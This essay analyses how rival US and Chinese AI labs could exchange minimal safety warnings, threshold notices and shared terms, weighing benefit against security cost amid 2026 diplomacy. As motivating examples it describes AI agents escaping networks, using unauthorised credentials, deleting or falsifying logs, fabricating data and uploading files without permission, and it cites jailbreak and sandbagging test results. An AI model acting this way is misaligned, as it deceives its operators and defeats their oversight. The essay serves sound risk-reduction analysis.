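# The minimal exchange between rival AI labs that would still reduce catastrophic risk

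## What could rival AI labs tell each other, and what channels exist?

A few companies and institutes in the United States and China train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They compete for customers and talent, their governments regard the contest as a matter of national power, and neither side has much reason to trust the other. Their systems and methods are broadly similar, so a fault that one lab finds in its own system may also exist, unnoticed, in a rival's. The question is how little these labs could tell each other and still make a catastrophe less likely.

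Suppose a lab in San Francisco has an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer by itself) testing software inside a closed network. Overnight, the agent finds a way out of the network, logs in to an outside server with a password nobody gave it, and deletes the record of what it did. Engineers notice only because a separate backup kept a copy of the record, and they fix the problem within a week. Meanwhile, a lab in Hangzhou is training a similar agent, and its engineers assume their logs are complete. A one-sentence warning from the San Francisco lab would prompt them to check for the same problem. But nobody at the San Francisco lab has an obvious person to send it to, and the lab's lawyers might well ask why it should help a competitor.

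VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report of a similar case, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to hide it.

### The basic terms

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Rival labs are frontier labs in competing countries, here the United States and China.

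Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot promptly stop or correct. The invented agent did not get that far, because its operators caught and repaired it. They saw a loss-of-control sign, which is behaviour, such as unauthorised action or deception of operators, that suggests operators could lose control. A lab that has seen such a sign is still in charge and has time to write to other labs, but once it has lost control it may have neither the time nor a clear idea of what to write.

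A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a lab says it will add safeguards. Typical examples are the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, or to break into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. A safety framework is the published policy in which a lab sets its thresholds and commits to specific safeguards for each.

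An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are public. A lab cannot recall such a model after release, so a warning that arrives a month late does nothing about the copies already in circulation. Some people also defend open release on safety grounds. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the United Nations Security Council that during the break-in, the safeguards in closed American models blocked his team's attempts to use them for defence, so the team fought the attack with an open model from China.

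### Three candidate messages

Three kinds of exchange are small enough to consider between labs that distrust each other. The sample messages are made up.

- In a warning, a lab tells a rival that it has seen a loss-of-control sign and what to look for. "One of our agents used a password nobody had given it and then edited its own activity log, so compare your agents' logs with an independent record."
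- In a threshold notice, a lab tells a rival that one of its models has reached a capability threshold, without explaining how. "A model of ours has reached the level of cyberattack ability at which our safety framework calls for extra safeguards."
- With shared terminology, the labs agree in advance what certain words mean. "When either of us writes 'unauthorised access', we mean any use of an account, machine or network that the operator did not approve, whether or not harm followed."

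A warning reveals how a system fails, while a threshold notice reveals how powerful a system has become, which is closer to what competitors most want to find out. Agreed definitions reveal very little by themselves, but they make messages easier to interpret. Engineers in Hangzhou who read "unauthorised access" in a report from a San Francisco lab would know whether it meant a break-in or a misconfigured permission.

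The minimal exchange is the smallest set of messages to which adding another item would weaken security more than it would reduce risk. It excludes several things people often mean by cooperation on AI safety. Sharing model weights would give a rival the model itself, and sharing training methods would let a competent lab build its own. Joint testing would give a rival's staff access to an unreleased system. A promise to slow down is worth little to either side unless each can check that the other is keeping it, and checking requires access to data centres that neither wants to open. The three remaining items require much less. The sender needs an hour and a contact address, and the receiver can act on the message by inspecting its own systems, without first deciding whether the sender is friendly.

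The three messages still have drawbacks, because even a single sentence can reveal a good deal. Whether any of them belongs in the minimal exchange depends on what it prevents and what it reveals.

### Contact between labs and contact between governments

Contact between labs involves different people from contact between governments and serves a different purpose. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that AI agents had got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not launched a deliberate attack. Only a government can give that assurance with authority. The engineers in Hangzhou need to know which log to check, rather than what anyone intended.

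A government channel could in principle carry both kinds of message, but a technical warning would have to pass through several officials before it reached another lab. The lab that saw the sign would have to report it to its own government. Officials there would have to judge it serious enough to pass on, and officials on the other side would have to understand it and find the labs that could use it. At each step, somebody might decide that the matter is too minor, too secret or too embarrassing to send further. Labs could avoid these steps by writing to each other directly, but they would lose two advantages of the government channel. A government can reach every lab in its country at once, and its approval would protect a company from the charge that it had privately helped a foreign competitor.

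The first step on that route is not yet in place, judging by comments to VOA from Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. He said both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country. He thought this would probably take dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

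### The official channel in 2026

American and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and the talks stalled before a second round. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held a "first" dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the Geneva talks. According to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report on the ministry's briefing by the Chinese business-news outlet Yicai, the discussion was held under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations, which puts trade negotiators in charge. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, and the US side proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

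Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that same week. On Friday 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced the same two things but used the term "AI". Some commentators likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", though Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

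Bessent gave the fullest official account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he described the dialogue as a guard against shared risks and a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and he confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Exchanging testing practice would go further than any of the three candidate messages, while the alert channel is closer to a warning. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an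 alert.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency's account, carried in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary of the talks included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also concerns weapons and command, which a warning between labs would not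 involve.

Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. On the morning of the September summit, by contrast, he had posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the two governments would negotiate them.

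The rivalry continued, and in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent, who is responsible for the American side of the dialogue, said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

It is uncertain whether the promised November round took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* (UDN), states that both sides confirmed a meeting for 27 November after several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. No other report of that date has surfaced. On 24 November, a caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. Searches in English and Chinese found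 no report of the meeting and no announcement about triggers or staff. This is only weak evidence that the meeting didn't happen, because the available coverage thins out around the date it was due. The presidents were next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What might set the channel off

There is no official definition, so several specialists have guessed at one, and their differences matter for labs. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, and gave the example of an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected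 behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and said that anything involving nuclear command should quickly reach the two leaders.

The invented agent reached one outside server and did no damage, so Chan's standard would not cover it. Triolo's would cover it only if the server was in China or the United States. If the agent had shown the same deception without leaving the closed network, neither standard would apply. Yet the deception would be equally worth knowing about for the engineers in Hangzhou in all these cases. A channel designed for incidents carries reports of harm, or at least trespass, that has already occurred. The warnings at issue between labs are mostly about signs of danger, such as this deception, and many of those signs have no effect outside the lab.

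A Chinese proposal comes closer. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), suggested topics for the November round after conversations that included people close to the Chinese negotiators. It proposed first defining what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control. It then proposed rules for which events a side must report, how fast, with what information, and what should follow if it fails to. This agenda includes shared terminology and something like a warning, at the level of governments. Neither it nor the American statements include a counterpart to the threshold notice. The public record does not show whether the idea has not come up or both governments regard it as too revealing.

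Even people who favour the official track have modest hopes for it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic aim was a conversation about how each country views the risks. Triolo believed the channel could stay useful in tense periods, provided the two sides find a way to protect sensitive information. That protection would matter even more in a channel between companies.

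### Contact between the labs themselves

Reporting on the autumn's diplomacy revealed no standing safety channel between American and Chinese frontier labs. This does not show that none exists, since reporters covering a summit had no particular reason to look for one, and individual researchers may well be in touch privately. The commentary by 玉渊谭天 mentions unofficial US-China dialogues and third-party organisations that travel between the two countries, but no channel through which one lab could warn another.

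Lab executives' public remarks have concerned governments and global arrangements. At the Security Council on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global alert system, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared incident reporting. A day earlier, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said she was "cautiously optimistic" about the US working with China on AI and called communication between the two nations a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). None of the executives offered in these reported remarks to open a line from their own company to a Chinese lab.

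Amodei also proposed, as Roytburg recounts it, that countries begin with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems for verifying each other's commitments, and only after that the alert system. If he is right, warnings have to wait for verification, which is the slow and intrusive part. The case for a minimal exchange depends on the opposite guess, that a lab can use a warning long before anyone can verify a promise.

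## How is the benefit of a message weighed against its security cost?

A warning may be useful without verification and still not be worth sending. The San Francisco lab whose agent left its network and deleted the record would gain something by warning the engineers in Hangzhou, since an accident there could also do damage in the United States, but it would also give something away. To compare the gain with the loss, the lab has to estimate the expected value of each, which is its size multiplied by its probability.

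### The benefit of one message

Take a single message about a single hazard, such as an agent that edits its own logs. The message prevents harm only if the rival's systems have the hazard, the rival would otherwise miss it, the rival acts on what it reads, and the action works. Each condition shrinks the benefit:

benefit = q × n × a × r × L

- q is the chance that the rival's systems share the hazard.
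- n is the chance that the rival would not learn of it in time anyway.
- a is the chance that the rival believes the message and acts on it.
- r is the share of the loss that its action then averts.
- L is the loss the sender should expect if the hazard is present in the rival's systems and nobody deals with it.

Each chance is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. So n is the chance that a lab with self-editing agents would overlook them, not the chance that a typical lab would. A lab with such agents has symptoms to notice, which may make n lower than the sender supposes.

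L is the sender's own loss, so it counts only the damage that the sender would suffer or cares about. An agent that ran out of control in Hangzhou, for example, would probably hurt people in China first. For the same reason, a company's L is likely to be smaller than its government's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that fall on third parties. A company could therefore decline to send a message that its government would want it to send, even if both had calculated correctly.

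*Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) models a case in which the sender has no stake in the reader's safety. A firm that discloses security information gains a little trust but risks losing customers to the firms that read it. If the risk outweighs the trust and the firms interact only once, the only equilibrium (a set of choices that no firm would change on its own) is that no firm discloses anything. Rival labs have a reason to disclose only because a disaster at one may harm the others.

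*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) presents a similar framework for judging whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would guard against misuse. Its factors include whether readers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they can absorb and apply it, and whether an effective defence exists, which correspond roughly to n, a and r. In one of its examples of a weak defence, a researcher published a way in 2003 to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. A building manager who believed the finding could still do little about it, so r was low. Comparing an agent's log with an independent record takes far less work than replacing a lock system.

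Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about deliberate misuse, where attackers and defenders are usually different people, though an appendix extends the framework to accidents. Between rival labs, the same people are on both sides, because the Hangzhou engineers who would fix the hazard also compete with the sender. The skill that helps them act on a warning also helps them learn things from it that help them compete.

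On this account, disclosure makes the most difference to readers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it unaided. Rival frontier labs are often above that zone and would find many hazards themselves. This lowers the benefit of telling them, but it also lowers the security cost, because a sender gives little away by revealing what the rival was about to learn.

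### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose the San Francisco lab makes the following guesses. Nobody has measured any of these figures, and they serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Message | q | n | a | r | Benefit as a share of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short warning | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Warning with technical detail | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.8% |
| Short warning after public reports of the hazard | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.375% |

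If the lab put L at $10 billion, the short warning would be worth $300 million to it, and the lab should send the warning if it expects the security cost to be lower. Technical detail, such as a description of the task that led the agent to cheat, would add 1.8% of L, or $180 million, by making the warning more convincing and the repair more thorough. The detail is worth including only if it adds less than that to the security cost.

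Public reports change the result far more, cutting n to 0.05 and the value of the short warning to $37.5 million. Better wording can't make up the difference. Even if the rival were certain to believe the warning and its repair were certain to avert the whole loss, the benefit would be 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5% of L, still less than the original 3%. A message that repeats public facts also reveals very little, so the benefit and the security cost would both be tiny.

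A lab needs a good reason to assume that n is low, though. Researchers sometimes justify publishing something risky by arguing that another group soon will. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and would have researchers ask what decision they want the whole field to make. The same reply applies to staying silent. If every American lab keeps quiet because another will probably warn Hangzhou, nobody sends the warning, and n was actually high.

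### How little anyone has measured

No one has measured q, n, a, r or L for messages between frontier labs, or the security cost. Errors in the estimates also multiply. If each of the four fractions behind the short warning could be half or double its value in the table, the benefit could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 48% of L.

The nearest evidence on *a* comes from notices that tell website owners and hosting companies about security holes. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reviews earlier studies of these notices and reports that recipients often distrusted them or took extra steps to check them. More detailed messages appeared to get more holes fixed, which somewhat supports the assumption that detail raises *a*. Hosting providers interviewed for the research in Help Net Security's *Why vulnerability reports stall inside shared hosting companies* (2025) said they took messages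 with technical evidence, such as logs, seriously regardless of who sent them. Even so, recipients fix only about 20 to 30% of the problems.

That range is close to the 0.3 in the example, but it combines a with r, since a hole can stay open either because the recipient ignored the notice or because the repair failed. A hosting company also has little reason to suspect that the sender wants to slow it down, whereas a rival lab might suspect this. But a frontier lab has more specialists to check a claim and more to lose by ignoring a true one. The figure for labs could be well above or well below 0.3.

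The evidence on r is thinner. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on whether these work in the long term. If the rival has released an open-weight model, a sender can partly test q by giving that model the same task and watching for the same behaviour, although the rival's unreleased models may behave differently. L is a guess about an event that has never happened.

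The technical detail in the example makes the warning 60% more valuable whatever the guesses for q, n and L, because these are the same in both versions and cancel out. So if a lab has decided that the short warning is worth its security cost, and the detail would raise that cost by less than 60%, the detail is worth sending too. The benefit also can't exceed L multiplied by the smallest of the four fractions. A lab that thinks it has a 1% chance of being believed should therefore value its message at no more than 1% of L, however sure it is of everything else.

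Expert rankings are a poor substitute for these estimates. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks sharing information and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. That suggests the activity is worth some effort, but a lab can't use a ranking of whole activities to decide whether to send a particular message to a rival.

### One item at a time

Suppose the short warning has a security cost of 1% of L, and the detailed version a cost of 4%. (These numbers are also invented.) The detailed version would pass a test of the whole message, because its benefit of 4.8% exceeds its cost. But the short warning would leave the lab better off, with a net gain of 2% of L instead of 0.8%. The added detail raises the security cost by 3% of L and the benefit by only 1.8%. A test of the whole message misses this loss because the gain from the short warning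 outweighs it.

Labs can find the minimal exchange by testing each item separately:

1. Start with no messages at all.
2. Add an item if it averts more expected loss than it adds in security cost, given what the labs already exchange.
3. Stop when every remaining item would fail.

The second step has to take account of existing messages because messages affect one another. A second warning about the same hazard is worth little, since the first has already reduced n. Agreed definitions avert nothing by themselves, so labs would reject them if they considered them first, but they could make every later warning easier to believe. If they raised a from 0.3 to 0.35, the short warning would be worth 3.5% of L instead of 3%, and other warnings would gain in the same way. Labs therefore need to test some items in combination before rejecting them. Security costs also combine, because a rival may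 be able to use two harmless facts to work out a third that the sender wanted to keep secret.

The US government makes this kind of decision about individual software flaws. An agency that discovers an unpublished flaw might want it repaired, or kept secret and used for intelligence. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the agency submits the flaw with a recommendation, other agencies with an interest agree or object, and a review board decides. The White House released parts of the process's charter in 2017. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, the board's criteria include how attackers might exploit the flaw, how much harm they could do, how likely an effective remedy is, and whether the flaw has intelligence value. The potential harm and the likelihood of an effective remedy play much the same role as L and r, but officials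 weigh them by judgement.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considered what the British and American governments' AI safety institutes should tell their counterparts in an international network. For each kind of information, she asked whether it was proprietary, and whether a leak could advance capabilities or endanger national security. Definitions of an AI incident raised few concerns. Detailed methods for testing dangerous capabilities fell into a "gray area", where the institutes should decide case by case. She advised against sharing test results from unreleased models or detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies, though she thought less detailed incident reports might be shareable.

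Her recipients were partner institutes, so an item she considers safe to give them may still be unsafe to give a competitor. But the benefit could be larger between labs, because a rival frontier lab can repair its own systems and a foreign institute usually can't. Her suggestion of a less detailed report is useful in both settings. For test results, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) similarly suggests reporting only that a model has passed a threshold, and setting the threshold high enough that the report reveals no fine detail.

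### Four kinds of security cost

So far the security cost has been a single number. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish four risks that a country takes when it works with a rival on AI safety:

- The work may advance the global frontier, so that the most capable systems become more capable, and possibly more dangerous, whoever builds them.
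- It may help the rival differentially, which narrows the leader's advantage even if the frontier stays where it is.
- It may expose sensitive information, including secrets about things other than AI. To estimate what an AI cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in depth.
- It may give openings for harm. A partner could hide a backdoor, which is a secret way in, in software that the two sides write together.

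The sample warning about edited logs would not advance the global frontier, since nobody could use it to build a better model. It would help the rival slightly by revealing that the sender has an agent able to find and use a stray password, which is a piece of existence information. More seriously, a hostile reader would learn that an intruder might be able to alter the sender's logs unnoticed until the sender repairs its systems. The San Francisco lab could avoid most of that risk by waiting until its engineers finished the repair, but the Hangzhou lab would then go a week longer without checking its logs. Computer security researchers face a similar choice, and they tend to give the software's maker time to prepare a repair before they tell the public.

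Bucknall and colleagues applied the four risks to four areas of joint work. Verification means ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a lab used to train it. Protocols are written procedures, standards and common definitions. Infrastructure is shared hardware and software for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Bucknall and colleagues rated them as follows:

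| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival differentially | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

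Protocols offer the best balance of benefit and security risk because they mostly record what both sides already know, although governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour themselves. Verification mainly confirms claims about a system without improving it, but the checking creates risks. Inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security equipment, and a partner might plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Infrastructure is unsafe to share because computing power meant for safety research can also train harmful systems.

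Evaluations pose a difficulty because testers have to find the most a model can do, and the techniques they use may be valuable to anyone. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction "think step by step", which significantly improved language models' results on many tasks and is now built into some reasoning models' standing instructions. It is only four words long, so even a short message can pose a security risk.

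The ratings are expert judgements, explained in prose without probabilities. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that their list of four risks is complete, and at least one plausible risk is missing. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* raises the concern that competing developers who see each other's test results might behave less responsibly. This could happen even if no secrets leaked.

The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area to future work, so its ratings cover only the costs. A "minimal" cost could still be too high for a warning worth 0.375% of L, while a "moderate" one might be well worth accepting for a warning about a severe hazard that the rival would otherwise miss. The paper itself states that rivals need not avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations.

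The ratings are also for areas of joint research, and only one of the three candidate messages fits neatly into them. Shared terminology is a kind of protocol, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest a common definition of an "AI incident". A threshold notice reports the outcome of an evaluation but leaves out the method, which is what they worry about most. A warning about a loss-of-control sign doesn't clearly belong to any of the four areas. The table is therefore good evidence that shared terminology carries little security risk, but weak evidence about the other two messages.

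### Is 25% safer worth 2% more capable?

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests weighing how much safer a technique would make a model against how much more capable it would make it. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. He favours limited exchanges about emerging threats and about tests for dangerous capabilities, but accepts that working out how to test for a capability is sometimes close to working out how to build it. Where technical exchanges seem too risky, he would have the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

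The 2% is what *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls a capabilities externality, a gain in general ability that accompanies a gain in safety. The paper asks researchers to report both gains together, as Sheehan's rule does. The rule is a sensible first filter that would exclude techniques that are mainly capability research labeled as safety work. However, his percentages are hypothetical, and there is no agreed scale for showing that a model has become 25% safer. Even with such a scale, the ratio could mislead in several ways.

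A ratio leaves out the size of the risk. If "25% safer" means a quarter less chance of disaster, it removes 2.5 percentage points from a one-in-ten chance and almost nothing from a one-in-a-million chance. The 2% gain in capability could be the same in both cases.

The rival might also use the capability part and ignore the safety part. Suppose the chance that it adopts the safety part is 0.3, and the chance that it wouldn't have found that part anyway is 0.4, as in the earlier example. The expected safety gain is then 25 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 3%. If the rival doesn't already have the capability part and is sure to use it, the ratio falls from 25:2 to 3:2. The tradeoff depends largely on whether the sender can explain the safety part without revealing the capability part, as the United States could when it shared basic designs for nuclear safety devices with the Soviet Union in the 1960s.

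Thresholds cause a different difficulty, because the same technique can make one lab safe and leave another unsafe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe only while its "safety range", the highest level of capability it can handle safely, stays above the level it has reached. Say a lab has reached level 100 and its safety range is 80. Sheehan's technique raises the range to 100 and the capability to 102, so the lab is still unsafe. With a starting range of 90, the same technique raises the range to 112.5, and the lab becomes safe. The ratio of safety gain to capability gain is the same in both cases, but in the first the lab could become safe only by holding back its more capable systems. A small capability gain can matter just as much if it brings a model to the level where it can, for example, break into well-defended computers.

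Competition may also cancel the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Trager, Bova, Emery-Xu, Stafford and Dafoe in which companies' systems can end up as risky as before, even after every company learns of a safety breakthrough. A company could use the breakthrough to lower risk at the same performance, but it may instead choose higher performance at the old risk to beat its competitors. Economists call this risk compensation. In the benefit formula, r could then be close to zero even though the technique works as promised.

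In this model, the safety gain lasts if companies are already at a performance limit, beyond which progress is prohibitively expensive, because they can't convert the extra safety into speed. Safety techniques may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, since those companies are the most likely to be at the limit already. Among moderately careful companies, a small improvement may achieve nothing, and total safety rises only once safety becomes cheap enough for them to reach the limit too. Total risk can even rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice.

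*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a common risk of disaster. The firms race perpetually when the risk is low but not when it is high. Sharing a technique that makes the race somewhat safer could therefore help keep it going, which is another reason for caution.

Risk compensation is probably a smaller problem for warnings than for techniques. A technique makes safety easier to achieve, so a competitor can use the effort it saves to move faster. From a warning, the lab in Hangzhou learns that its agent is more dangerous than its engineers had believed, which gives them a reason to slow down until they have repaired the fault. After the repair, the agent is about as safe as they had assumed, so they have no extra safety to trade for speed.

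## What do rival labs already learn about each other?

Public reports of a hazard make a private warning less valuable because they reduce n, the chance that the rival would not otherwise learn of the hazard in time. A lot of information already reaches the Hangzhou lab without a private channel, and the San Francisco lab has to know what that information is to estimate n.

### What the labs publish themselves

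American labs usually release a system card with a major new model. It describes what the model can do, how the lab tested it and which safeguards the lab added. Chinese engineers could read the same card that Meserole (2026) cited in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* when he told a US House subcommittee that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench. CyBench tests how well an agent finds and exploits software flaws by itself.

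Meserole also argued that the advance should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, researchers extrapolated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and predicted a rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models of early 2026 scored around 80%, and Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos. A rival can use the same method to estimate roughly when the next advance will come, but not which lab will get there first or how the new model will misbehave.

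Some failures are also public. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents used an exposed access key to try to fetch historical data during training, then made the data up when the attempt failed. Another agent uploaded files to the internet without permission so that it could cite them in an answer. Researchers at a rival lab in Hangzhou who read these accounts already have a reason to check what their own agents do with exposed credentials.

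Chinese institutions publish their own safety work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) is a set of frontier-risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) has eight contributors, three of whom work at the Chinese lab Z.AI. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an American lab can test them for as long as it likes. A Chinese lab can do little more with a closed American model than send it prompts and read the answers.

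### Tests of the other country's models

The *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) cites US government research on R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. Standard jailbreaks, techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, drew harmful responses from it 94% of the time, versus 8% for comparable American systems. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites a separate evaluation in which another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. The developers of both models can read these results, so outside testers have in effect already warned them.

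Chinese researchers test American models in the same way. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated 18 language models available by 10 July 2025. Nine were American (four from Meta, two each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one from Google), eight came from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and one came from the French company Mistral. All five closed models were American.

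The researchers covered seven areas of risk: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between agents. They considered where a model would be deployed, who or what would pose the threat, and which abilities would make the harm possible. From this they defined red lines for intolerable outcomes and yellow lines as early warnings. A model in the green zone is suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until its developer has reduced the risk.

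No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. On biology and chemistry, the researchers tested whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols, how much they knew about hazardous substances, and whether they refused to share that knowledge. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and thought any firmer claim would need more detailed study. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* says the tests "identified biological and chemical risks in most models", which is a stronger claim than the researchers made.

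To assess deception, the researchers tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure and whether they would deliberately do badly on a test to hide their abilities. Most models stayed in the green zone, but several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fell in the yellow zone. Newer models also had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

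The laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) seven months later. This version leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion, but adds tests of agents that go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools, and it proposes countermeasures. An American lab can therefore see how a leading Chinese institute defines and measures dangerous behaviour, and how it would respond. The laboratory's 2025 agent tests used software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so testers in China and the West already share some tools.

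### Unofficial talks and leaks

Track II meetings are unofficial talks among experts. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held them on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander credit these talks with helping to prepare the official Geneva meeting in 2024. The talks also contributed to a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from terrorists and other non-state actors.

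Such meetings reveal what experts on the other side worry about, but the other side would probably learn of a finding about one lab's agent late, if at all. In May 2026, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, was still recommending technical exchanges on safety evaluation, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about AI incidents, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. This suggests that the unofficial talks were not already meeting those needs.

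Rivals also learn from leaks. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes remarks to investors in which DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. An American competitor probably learns more about DeepSeek's position from those remarks than it would from a threshold notice, but they don't help an engineer who wants to know which log to check.

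### The Frontier Model Forum

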